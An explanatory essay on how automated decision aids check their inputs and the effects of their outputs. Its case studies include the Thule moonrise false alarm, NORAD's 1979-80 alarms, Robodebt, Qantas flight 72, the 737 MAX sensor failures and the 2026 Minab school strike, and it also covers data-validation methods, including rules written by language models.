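# How Automated Decision Aids Check Their Inputs and the Effects of Their Outputs

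## Decision aids, their inputs and their effects

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a warning, score, diagnosis or recommendation to act on. Examples include hospital software that proposes a drug dose, a welfare office's fraud score, a cockpit alarm and a radar network that reports incoming missiles. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study of military systems for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also includes everyday tools such as navigation apps and shopping sites that suggest products. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and may accept, change or reject it. Holland Michel insists that the decision belongs to the reviewer, even when they do exactly what the system proposed.

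*The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) sketches a program for administering drugs. Its designers must decide how to model the body's absorption of the drug, perhaps as proportional to weight, to body surface area, or to some function of weight, age and sex. Suppose they choose weight and set the dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram (an invented figure). A nurse weighs the patient (the measurement) and enters 70 kg in the chart (the record). The program applies its dosing rule (the model) and displays 350 mg (the output). A doctor approves the dose and the nurse injects it (the action). The result is the drug's effect on the patient.

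If the chart entry is four months old and the patient has since lost 20 kg, the dose should be 250 mg by the same rule. The program's arithmetic is correct, but it still displays 350 mg, which is 40 percent too much.

An engineer could check whether a program follows its specification, the formal statement of what it should do. For example, the specification might require a dose of 350 for a weight of 70. Because the program and the specification are both texts, the engineer can compare them at a desk, sometimes by mathematical proof. A separate check is whether the specification and the data fit the world, including whether this patient weighs 70 kg today and whether weight is the right thing to dose by. This check requires outside evidence and continues after the program produces its output, because a recommendation has consequences once somebody acts on it. The remaining question is how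 much of this checking a machine can do, and who or what does the rest.

### Five ways an input can be invalid

A valid input is true of the case, current, and fit for the use the aid makes of it. The weight on the patient's chart could fail that standard in five ways:

- Malformed: the weight field holds a date of birth.
- Mismeasured: the scale reads 4 kg heavy.
- Stale, meaning once true and no longer so: the patient has lost 20 kg since the weighing.
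- Unfit for this use: the weight is right, but 10 kg of it is retained fluid, which the dosing rule does not allow for.
- False or forged: nobody weighed the patient and someone typed in a guess, or a thief raised the figure to get more of the drug.

Only the malformed entry is visibly wrong. The others look like ordinary weights, which is a large part of the difficulty in checking them. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip failed in a computer at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attack. The computer sent out routine messages in which the number of launched missiles normally read 000, and the fault turned some of the zeros into 2s. Command posts therefore received reports that 2, and then 200, submarine-launched missiles were on their way, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).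 The number 200 was well formed but false, although nobody had forged it.

Seven months earlier, on 9 November 1979, data from software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow reached NORAD's regular warning display. The data were suitable for a test but not for a live warning.

Unfitness for use is probably the hardest of the five faults to catch, because every figure in the record can be true. Holland Michel points out in the ICRC study that the number of calls between two phones is a plain count. An analyst who reads that count as a sign that two people belong to the same organization has to assume several other things, including that nobody else uses those phones. Journalists visit and phone some of the same people that al-Qaeda members do, and SKYNET, an American analytics system that used location and phone data, gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of belonging to al-Qaeda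 than it gave many actual members.

### The moon over Thule

The United States built its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to get at least 15 minutes' notice of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first station, near Thule in Greenland, began initial operation on 1 October 1960. According to the Air Defense Command's own account, Thomas Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, four antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, sent out two fans of radar pulses, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizontal. A computer could estimate a missile's path from the echoes, and displays at NORAD in Colorado were meant to show where the missiles had come from, where they would land and how many minutes remained.

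On 5 October the moon rose into the beams, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time.

A radar measures distance by the delay between a pulse and its echo. For an object at the limit of these antennas' range, about 2,500 nautical miles, the delay is about three hundredths of a second. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* later explained that echoes from the moon took 2.6 seconds and looked exactly like reflections from much nearer missiles on the screens. The system had misinterpreted real echoes from a real object. A radar that sends repeated pulses can make this mistake because it can match a late echo with a recent pulse.

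Accounts of the next half hour differ widely. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Time described bombers poised on the runways and "a frantic flap" across the continent. Henry Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, wrote that the Canadian air marshal in command needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. The official histories describe a much calmer response. Ray records that no predictions of impact followed the alarm, so NORAD's staff treated it as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a later study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same account and adds that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also treated the alarm as false.

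The official versions deserve more weight because they drew on military records and were written for readers with security clearances, not for a public that needed calming. They also agree that the impact points were missing, a detail absent from the dramatic versions. Smith, who relied on newspaper reports from December 1960, credits the staff's common sense, since international tension was fairly low, the system was brand new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, because the staff had two outputs that disagreed and also knew about circumstances that radar could not detect.

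The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon, and the planners may not have thought of it because lunar radar echoes had been so hard to obtain. According to DDRE (1961), a Pentagon assessment of missile defense from April 1961, detecting one had been a notable feat only a few years earlier, but the new high-powered transmitters now produced them in large numbers. Budget limits also played a part, because they delayed the tracking radars originally planned for Thule, whose functions included reducing false alarms. Construction of the first began in the month of the alarm and ended in July 1961.

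### Why correct code did not help

Smith asked whether proving the 1960 warning program correct would have prevented the false alarm caused by the moon, and concluded that it would not. By the time he wrote, computer scientists had spent two decades on program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what it should, and the Defense Department was funding the work.

Before designers write any code, they form a model, a simplified description of the relevant part of the world, such as missiles with speeds and paths, or patients with weights. Every model has to leave things out, because nobody could compute with everything. The designers then write a specification, which states in the model's terms what the system should do, and a program, which sets out in the same terms how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy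 the specification. Anything missing from the model is also missing from the specification and the program. If the model includes missiles and meteors but not the moon, the program can still be proved correct against its specification.

Smith wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because the proof relates a program only to its specification. It does not address how the model relates to the world, and Smith wrote that there was no theory of that relation at all. But a dose calculated from a patient's recorded weight is injected into the patient, whose actual weight may differ.

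Specifications can also miss what their own authors want. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors:

A × B = C

A programmer proves that the program meets this specification, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then adds the conditions that A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1. The next version might return −1 and −14, which still meets the specification. Smith thought such proofs had some value, because trying to write one forces people to spell out their model, and they often find bugs in the process.

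Simulation would not solve this problem, because its builders work from the same model as the program's designers. Anything the model omits, such as the moon, would be missing from the simulation too. In real use, a machine can do some of the checking against the world by itself, as long as it has suitable sensors and its mistakes are small enough to recover from. Smith describes an industrial robot that forms an internal picture of a wheel on a conveyor belt, reaches for the wheel, and uses cameras or force sensors to check whether the picture was right.

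A permanent fix at Thule corrected the omission of the moon by keeping moon echoes out of the computer. According to Ray, the next false alarms came from electrical interference, which investigators traced to vehicles near the antennas and to test equipment. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at Thule and its sister station in Alaska until a modification in July 1961 stopped them. This history can be read as support for Smith's closing line, that "there will always be another moon-rise", and equally as an account of a system that improved because its failures were survivable.

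Thompson distinguishes systems by whether people can survive their failures. A billing program that sends a customer a demand for £0.00 has followed its specification in a case that nobody foresaw, and the company can apologize and change the rule. A system that launches missiles on warning allows no such correction after a mistake, so Thompson concludes that software of this sort can serve only as an adviser to people. He also says that reliable automatic launch on warning will never exist. His argument does not quite establish this. He shows that designers cannot guarantee a complete list of circumstances, but not how often the omissions would matter or whether people would do better in the same few minutes.

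The software-safety specialist Nancy Leveson has since taken up Smith's theme, writing in a column quoted by egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". This seems plausible as a generalization about software, but decision aids also run on hardware, and the Pentagon traced the June 1980 alarms to both a broken chip and faulty message design.

### What happens after the output

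A downstream effect is anything that happens because someone acted on an aid's output. The action may affect the person concerned, the reviewer's later behaviour, or the data the aid receives afterwards.

A correct output can still have a harmful effect on the person it concerns. The ICRC study describes a targeting system that correctly detects an enemy soldier. If the soldier is wounded and out of the fight, attacking him may still be illegal, so the label "soldier" is not enough to determine whether an attack is lawful.

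Effects on the reviewer build up over time. A doctor who has seen an aid recommend a hundred sensible doses may stop working them out by hand. False alarms can have the opposite effect and make reviewers trust an aid less. NORAD sent up ten fighter aircraft during the November 1979 false alarm but none in June 1980, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that the command had learned something. Perhaps it had, but a habit of discounting alarms would be dangerous in a real attack.

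Acting on an aid's output changes the data collected afterwards. The patient's next blood test, for example, will reflect the drug as well as the disease. When the aid uses the changed data to produce its next output, the cycle is a feedback loop. In 1980, after Strategic Air Command responded to the false count by sending bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, journalists asked whether Soviet warning systems could detect that alert, so that each side would treat the other's precautions as evidence of attack. A US defense official would not rule this out, but no such chain reaction took place.

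The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person watches a system's outputs and has the authority to change, reject or stop them. In some fields this is a legal duty. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without adequately checking other evidence, which experimenters have measured in many kinds of reviewer. The ICRC therefore also asks that reviewers understand the system's limits, have time and another source to compare with the output, and be able in practice to disregard it. Smith had argued that giving a person a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should worry us for much the same reasons as giving the decision to a machine, since both would be reasoning from a partial model.

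In November 1979, reviewers could check a warning of a Soviet missile attack against other warning systems. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, that he took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then a second call reporting 2,200. One minute before he meant to telephone the president, he learned in a third call that the other systems showed no launches. NORAD officers told a senator that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

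## Rules that reject malformed or contradictory records

A lot of checking happens before a decision aid produces any output, when software tests each incoming record against written rules about what it may contain. Such rules are cheap to run and give the same answer every time, and anyone who can read them can see why a record failed. A hospital might apply four kinds to the weight field of its dosing aid:

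- Type: the weight must be a number, which excludes a date of birth.
- Range: the weight must lie between 2 and 300 kg.
- Completeness: the field must have an entry.
- Consistency between fields: the weight must fit the other entries, so a two-week-old patient cannot weigh 70 kg.

A placeholder can easily pass a completeness check. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) calls such entries disguised missing values. Its examples, some from work with the Austrian Post, include a street named "Unknown" and a birth date of 1 January 1900.

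Consistency rules are harder to write because the facts they depend on are irregular. The Austrian postal code 4232 covers nine municipalities and Vienna has 23 codes, so a rule that checks codes against cities needs a list of permitted pairs, which somebody has to maintain. Neglected rules can also fail silently, as when a drug's code changes and an alert tied to the old code stops appearing.

### Pounds read as kilograms

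Suppose a nurse weighs a 70 kg patient on a scale that shows pounds and enters 154. The aid reads the entry as kilograms and, at 5 mg per kilogram, recommends 770 mg instead of 350 mg. The entry passes the checks because it is a number within the range of 2 to 300 kg. Some adults do weigh 154 kg, so the hospital can't prevent this error by lowering the upper limit.

Last month's entry was 70 kg, and the ratio of the two gives the error away:

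154 ÷ 70 = 2.2

A weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms is 2.2 times too high, and hardly anyone more than doubles their weight in a month. A rule that flags any doubling or halving would catch this error and rarely interrupt anyone. A rule that flags changes of 10 percent would catch smaller mistakes too, but it would also flag real weight loss and fluid retention. Neither rule would help with a new patient, who has no earlier weight to compare, or if last month's nurse had also entered the weight in pounds.

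*Using a computerized provider order entry system*, an account of prescribing software at a children's hospital, also warns that staff who think in pounds and dose in kilograms could more than double a dose. The hospital wanted alerts for extremely low and high weights, but many of its patients were very light because of chronic illness, and a growing number were obese. Tight limits would have produced so many alerts that doctors might have stopped reading them.

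To measure how many errors different checks catch, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, generated artificial collections of about 1,300 scientific measurements each and corrupted 15 percent of the entries in known ways. A range check raised no false alarms but caught only 38 percent of the unit errors, because the rest stayed within plausible limits. A consistency check applied to the 40 percent of records that included two extra quantities whose product had to equal the main one. It caught 82 percent of the errors in those records, or about a third of the errors in the whole collection. When comparisons with other reports and with a model's predictions were added, the checks together caught every unit error and 81 percent of all errors. Most of the missed errors were plausible values, such as a number filed under a similar material.

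Those percentages depend on the mix of errors that the researchers chose. They also audited part of their real database, which software compiles by reading physics papers. Among 112 values from three difficult papers that had already passed a strict set of checks, they found 30 defective ones. A few additional rules caught 21 of the 30.

Software can also suggest corrections. When a value is off by almost exactly a factor of ten, Manoj and colleagues treat it as a slipped decimal point, keep the original, and store the shifted value as a suggestion. In the artificial data, 92 percent of these repairs were right, and the rest were other errors that happened to fall near a factor of ten. A dosing aid could do the same with a factor of 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram, by showing the nurse "70 kg?" and waiting for an answer.

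### The Fellegi–Holt method

When a record breaks a consistency rule, at least one field is wrong, but it is often unclear which one. Statistical offices face this problem in censuses because they can't telephone every household whose answers conflict. Ivan Fellegi and David Holt published a general solution in 1976. According to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, an article in Statistics Canada's journal, most automatic editing in official statistics is based on their method.

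A census record might list a person as 14 years old, married, and the spouse of the household head. Under the census office's two rules, a person cannot be both under 15 and married, or both unmarried and the head's spouse.

The method first derives any further rules that the written ones imply. For example, if nobody under 15 can be married and a household head's spouse must be married, then nobody under 15 can be a household head's spouse. The software then tests the record against all three rules.

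| Forbidden combination | Origin | Record: 14, married, spouse |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 and married | written | broken |
| Unmarried and spouse of head | written | satisfied |
| Under 15 and spouse of head | implied | broken |

Any repair has to change at least one field in every broken rule. One broken rule involves age and marital status, and the other involves age and relationship to the head of household. Age appears in both, so changing the age is enough, and no other single change would work. The age is then replaced with one of 15 or more, often copied from a similar record that passes every rule.

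Without the implied rule, the software would find only one broken rule, and changing "married" to "single" would seem to fix the record as well as changing the age. But that change would produce a single person who is the head's spouse, which breaks the other written rule. Generating implied rules can take a lot of computation. Winkler and Chen (2001), at the US Bureau of the Census, noted that in some situations software cannot generate all of them because there are more than 10³⁰ distinct patterns.

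Changing as few fields as possible makes sense if errors are rare and independent. If each field is wrong in one record out of a hundred, an error in one particular field alone is about a hundred times as likely as errors in a particular pair. But the 14-year-old may be the head's daughter, and whoever filled in the form may have ticked two boxes meant for her mother. In that case the two errors have the same cause, and the method replaces the age, which is the only correct entry of the three.

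An office that trusts some fields more than others can give the more trusted fields higher weights. If age has a weight of 3 and the other two fields have a weight of 1 each, the repair with the lowest total weight, which is 2, is to make the girl single and a daughter. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* counts editing operations instead of fields, so a single slip that altered two fields could count once.

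A census can tolerate some wrong repairs because it mainly publishes totals, and Fellegi and Holt wanted repairs to preserve the overall distribution of answers. A decision aid acts on the individual record, so if a record used to calculate a dose or a debt contains a contradiction, it is usually sensible to hold the case and ask somebody.

### Schemas in machine-learning pipelines

A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains a model on it and gives the model new cases. It tends to keep running on bad data because a model will compute a score from almost any numbers. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes the system Google built to catch bad data. Hundreds of Google's product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. The system compares each new batch with a schema, which lists the expected fields and the types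 and values allowed in each. Software can draft the schema from a sample of past data, and engineers then correct it.

A schema drafted from past data does not reflect what the next program in the chain needs. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) illustrates this with an invented travel company that drafts its rules with Deequ, an Amazon tool. One night a completed booking arrives without an email address. The rules allow it, and the program that emails discounts to customers crashes. The next night the rules reject a batch because it contains an unfamiliar location, "GER", that every program in the chain could have handled.

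PrismaDV uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to read the code that will use the data. The model lists the code's assumptions about the data and writes tests for them. Chen and colleagues compared PrismaDV with Deequ and with TensorFlow Data Validation, the open-source form of Google's system. One trial used 63 good and 63 bad samples. A larger one ran 60 programs on 25 corrupted batches each. Of the 1,500 combinations, 827 were safe and 673 were harmful. The table shows the number of wrong decisions.

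| Tool | False alarms, 63 good samples | Misses, 63 bad samples | False alarms, 827 safe cases | Misses, 673 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 31 | 31 | 475 | 217 |
| Deequ | 19 | 36 | 693 | 113 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 2 | 15 | 112 | 305 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 21 | 230 | 195 |

In the small trial, Google's tool did about as well as chance, while statistical novelty tests, which measure how unusual a batch is, rejected every good sample. PrismaDV made far fewer mistakes overall, but with GPT-5 it missed 45 percent of the harmful cases in the larger trial, more than either of the older tools. Deequ missed few of them mainly because it rejected nearly everything, including 84 percent of the safe cases. The GPT-5 version might suit a nightly sales report, but its misses would be alarming for drug doses. Both language models date from 2025,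 and newer ones may do better. The larger trial used programs written by a language model and errors inserted by the researchers, so error rates in a working company could be higher or lower.

### Language models that write or apply the rules

*A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) argues for having language models write plausibility tests for medical data because people could not define a rule for every clinical situation by hand. Commercial and open-source checking tools have started to offer similar help. *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) mentions Soda and Great Expectations as examples, but judges that language models are not yet reliable enough for the job.

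Glock and colleagues give a language model a faulty record and ask for rules that would have caught the error. Their software discards rules that don't run, don't flag the original error, or duplicate other rules. An ordinary checking tool then applies the remaining rules, which keeps costs down and avoids giving the model every customer's details.

The rules were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors flagged. The average over three models and five datasets was 0.66. Rules for extra text inside a field, such as a district name after a postal code, scored 0.87, while rules for contradictions between fields scored only 0.4. The average somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because it includes trials in which the model was given the error's type and location, or even the corrected record. Scores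 were 0.33 higher when the model was told the error's type and column than when it saw only the faulty record, which is all an organisation would usually have.

The rules that raised no false alarms alone caught at least half of the faulty records in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, which held tax records, allowing six false alarms raised the share caught to 99.6 percent.

Other trials also had mixed results. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model wrote 25 tests, of which 9 added useful coverage, 4 were duplicates and 12 contributed nothing, though the full set matched an expanded set written by people. The method in *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) had F1 scores between 0.59 and 1.00 on eight public datasets. It scored 0.86 on hospital records, while an earlier error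 detector, ED2, scored 0.99.

A language model can also correct records directly, without writing any rules, but this looks riskier. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, gave models a table of films in which some entries had a range of years instead of a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the right year in 91 percent of cases. When the researchers replaced the names with invented ones made of English words, its accuracy fell to 18 percent, although the candidate years had not changed. The model had apparently relied on knowing the films. A rule that always picked the middle year would have been right in 167 of 190 cases.

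In another test, the researchers assigned well-known films to different directors and asked models to correct any errors. Under the standard prompt, commercial models changed 68 to 100 percent of these entries to the real director. When explicitly instructed to rely on the table, they changed 0 to 40 percent. Language models have no information about most patients and benefit claimants, so scores on famous films and hospitals probably overstate how well the models would repair those people's records. A model might also replace an unusual but true entry with a more typical one.

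### Robodebt

Accurate records can pass every check in this section and still lead to a wrong decision. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the Department of Human Services obtained their annual income from the tax office and averaged it over the year. If the average exceeded what a recipient had reported, the difference looked like undeclared income.

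Consider someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, at 2,000 a fortnight, and then lost the job. This person claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. A year has 26 fortnights, so the averaged income is:

26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight

The calculation therefore assigns 13,000 dollars of income, or 1,000 dollars a fortnight, to the 13 fortnights on benefits, when the true figure is zero. Suppose the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 (invented figures). An income of 1,000 dollars would reduce it by 450, so the person would appear to owe 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars when they owe nothing.

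The annual figure is plausible in size, belongs to the right person, and is true. It is also consistent with the fortnightly reports, because 13 fortnights at 2,000 dollars and 13 at zero add up to 26,000 dollars. An annual total fixes only the sum of the 26 fortnightly incomes, and averaging assumes that they were all equal. That assumption is reasonable for someone with a steady job all year, but people often claim benefits because their income has changed. The mismatch between the average and the fortnightly reports might have justified asking for payslips, but it was not evidence of a debt.

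By the end of 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. Mortgage Business reports that it raised a total of 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, found that income averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and unlawful. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this description on the day of publication in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes also wrote of families who received debt notices at Christmas and of an account of a young man's suicide. Extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) include criticism of the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, which both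 oversee government agencies.

In June 2026 a court approved a settlement for victims of the Robodebt scheme, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. After several such lawsuits, the scheme had by then cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News reported in 2023 that the Royal Commission had advised against a compensation scheme because it would be too complex to set up, and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the latest lawsuit appealed in August over its own share. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September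 parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, which exempts the payments from tax and from the income tests that determine welfare benefits.

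## Comparing sensors and records with independent sources

A hospital scale that reads 4 kg heavy produces weights that pass every written rule. To find the fault, staff need another source for the patient's weight, such as a second scale. The second scale is independent if it does not share the first one's causes of error. If a technician adjusted both scales with the same faulty test weight, they would agree and both be wrong.

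A decision aid can check a reading against one from a duplicate sensor, a prediction, or records that someone else keeps. These comparisons reveal only disagreement, so they miss an error that affects both sources in the same way.

### Voting among sensors

If two scales show 70 kg and 154 kg for the same patient, software can detect that at least one is wrong, but not which. If a third scale shows 71 kg, the 154 kg reading is probably wrong. Averaging the three readings would give 98 kg, which is not a useful estimate. The median, or middle value, is 71 kg, and it would still be 71 kg if the faulty scale showed 1,540 kg.

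Suppose each of three sensors fails 1 percent of the time, and the failures are independent. The vote can go wrong only if at least two sensors fail together. There are three possible pairs, and there is also a small chance that all three fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of a wrong reading is about 0.03 percent, less than a thirtieth of the chance with a single sensor. The true chance is slightly lower, because when two sensors fail in opposite directions, the middle reading is still the good one.

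Now suppose that a shared fault, such as ice covering the sensors or a bug in their common software, disables all three 0.1 percent of the time. The shared fault is more than three times as likely as the independent failures, and it brings the total to about 0.13 percent. Two more sensors of the same type would cut the independent part to about 0.001 percent, since three of the five would have to fail, but the total would still be 0.10 percent. A sensor that works on a different principle would probably help more, because the shared fault might not affect it.

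The likelihood of a shared fault is also harder to estimate. A manufacturer can test a thousand sensors and count how many fail, but a fault common to all of them may not show up until certain weather or a software update triggers it.

### Testing a reading against a prediction

Software can also check a single sensor against a prediction. For example, it can predict an aircraft's altitude from its altitude a second earlier and its rate of climb. Engineers call the difference between the prediction and the reading the residual. Some difference is normal because sensors are noisy and predictions are inexact. The test therefore compares the residual with its expected variance, which is the average squared residual when everything works.

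Take a prediction of 100, a reading of 112 and an expected variance of 16:

(100 − 112)² ÷ 16 = 144 ÷ 16 = 9

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy sensor scores above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. A score of 9 is well over that threshold, and a healthy sensor would reach it about once in 370 readings, so the software rejects or flags the reading. A reading of 107 would have scored 3.06 and passed.

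A threshold that falsely flags 5 percent of correct readings suits a nurse who weighs a patient once a day. With a sensor that sends a reading every second, it would set off 180 false alarms an hour, so the designers need a threshold that flags fewer readings, which also lets larger errors through. The variance matters as much as the threshold. If the prediction is poor and the expected variance is 100, the same reading of 112 scores only 1.44.

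Comparing a sensor's reading with a predicted value is a poor way to detect slow faults, because the prediction usually comes from the same sensor's earlier readings. If a scale reads a few grams heavier each day, the predicted weight rises too, and the difference between them stays small. The prediction isn't independent evidence that the reading is correct, because both are affected by the same fault.

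A large residual also doesn't identify what caused it. The patient who lost 20 kg in four months would produce much the same residual as a broken scale. An aid that automatically discarded surprising readings would discard them when the patient's condition had changed most, and the doctor would go on dosing by the old weight.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was carrying 303 passengers from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. As Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* explains, these units supply three flight control computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle gets too high, so the computers push the nose down to prevent a stall.

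Two minutes after one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false values, the computers pitched the aircraft down while it was cruising level. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in an interim report that the other two units had worked correctly the whole time. Its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), put the number of injured passengers at 110 or more.

The computers did compare the three units. Normally they used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. According to FlightGlobal, if the values differed significantly, the computers held the last valid one for 1.2 seconds. With round, invented numbers, the sequence that defeated this filter runs as follows:

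1. All three units report 2 degrees, and the computers use 2 degrees.
2. Unit 1 jumps to 50 degrees. The computers detect the disagreement and go on using 2 degrees.
3. Unit 1 drops back to 2 degrees before the 1.2 seconds are over.
4. The hold ends just as unit 1 jumps to 50 again. The computers accept the new value as valid. The average of units 1 and 2 is now 26 degrees, and the nose goes down.

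Holding the last good value is a reasonable way to deal with one brief glitch, since an airliner's angle of attack in cruise rarely changes much in a second. The designers had not allowed for a unit that produced a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first. The ATSB still considered the algorithm "very effective" in general. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Investigators never learned what had triggered the spikes, but they found two other flights on which a unit had malfunctioned similarly without any sudden dive.

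The aircraft had enough good data to avoid the accident, since a median of the three angles would have stayed at 2 degrees through every spike from unit 1. The flaw was in the rule for handling a disagreement, and an extra sensor would not necessarily have fixed it. Airbus's rewritten rule still averages units 1 and 2, but the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that it drops the 1.2-second hold and adds further checks for consistency among the three values. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

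### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a control function called MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when that sensor showed a high angle. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

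On both flights the second sensor was working, so subtracting one reading from the other would have revealed the fault. Boeing's revised software makes that comparison and keeps MCAS off when the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong. That is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but two sensors would not be enough for a function that had to keep working.

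### Records that go out of date

An aircraft sensor sends new data many times a second, while a database entry can go unrevised for decades. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the buildings in a military database change their use each year. If nobody revises the entries, about 10 percent would be wrong after ten years and 18 percent after twenty. An old entry looks the same whether or not the building has changed, so finding the outdated entries requires a source outside the database.

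On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Most of the victims were children, but counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two strikes that day, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab.

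The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis that draws on reporting by The New York Times, says the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and had its own public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to the US military, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly drew up the coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images.

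Several independent sources could have corrected the entry. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found separate entrances in satellite images from 2015 and 2016 and an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had advertised itself online for years.

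The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that a US intelligence analyst had also noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

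According to the same report, officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. Repeated reviews add little if each starts from the same label, just as extra sensors add little if they share a fault. Just Security makes this point about the military lawyers who examine proposed targets, since a legal review that takes the agency's classification as given would not have found the error.

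Newer images alone might not have been enough. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the fence and the play area appeared. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests that such images could still mislead because reviewers who had been told the site was military, and who did not compare the images with earlier ones, had little reason to doubt it. One source told The Intercept (2026) that nobody should strike based only on an image and a label from a single agency, and that officers should corroborate both with other intelligence as close to real time as possible.

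The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after a similar failure. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets held the embassy's correct location. Checking the databases against each other therefore could not have revealed the error.

### What the Pentagon has acknowledged

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to a CNN story on KEYT, a local news site, an independent investigation sent its findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers, so they had to be investigated further.

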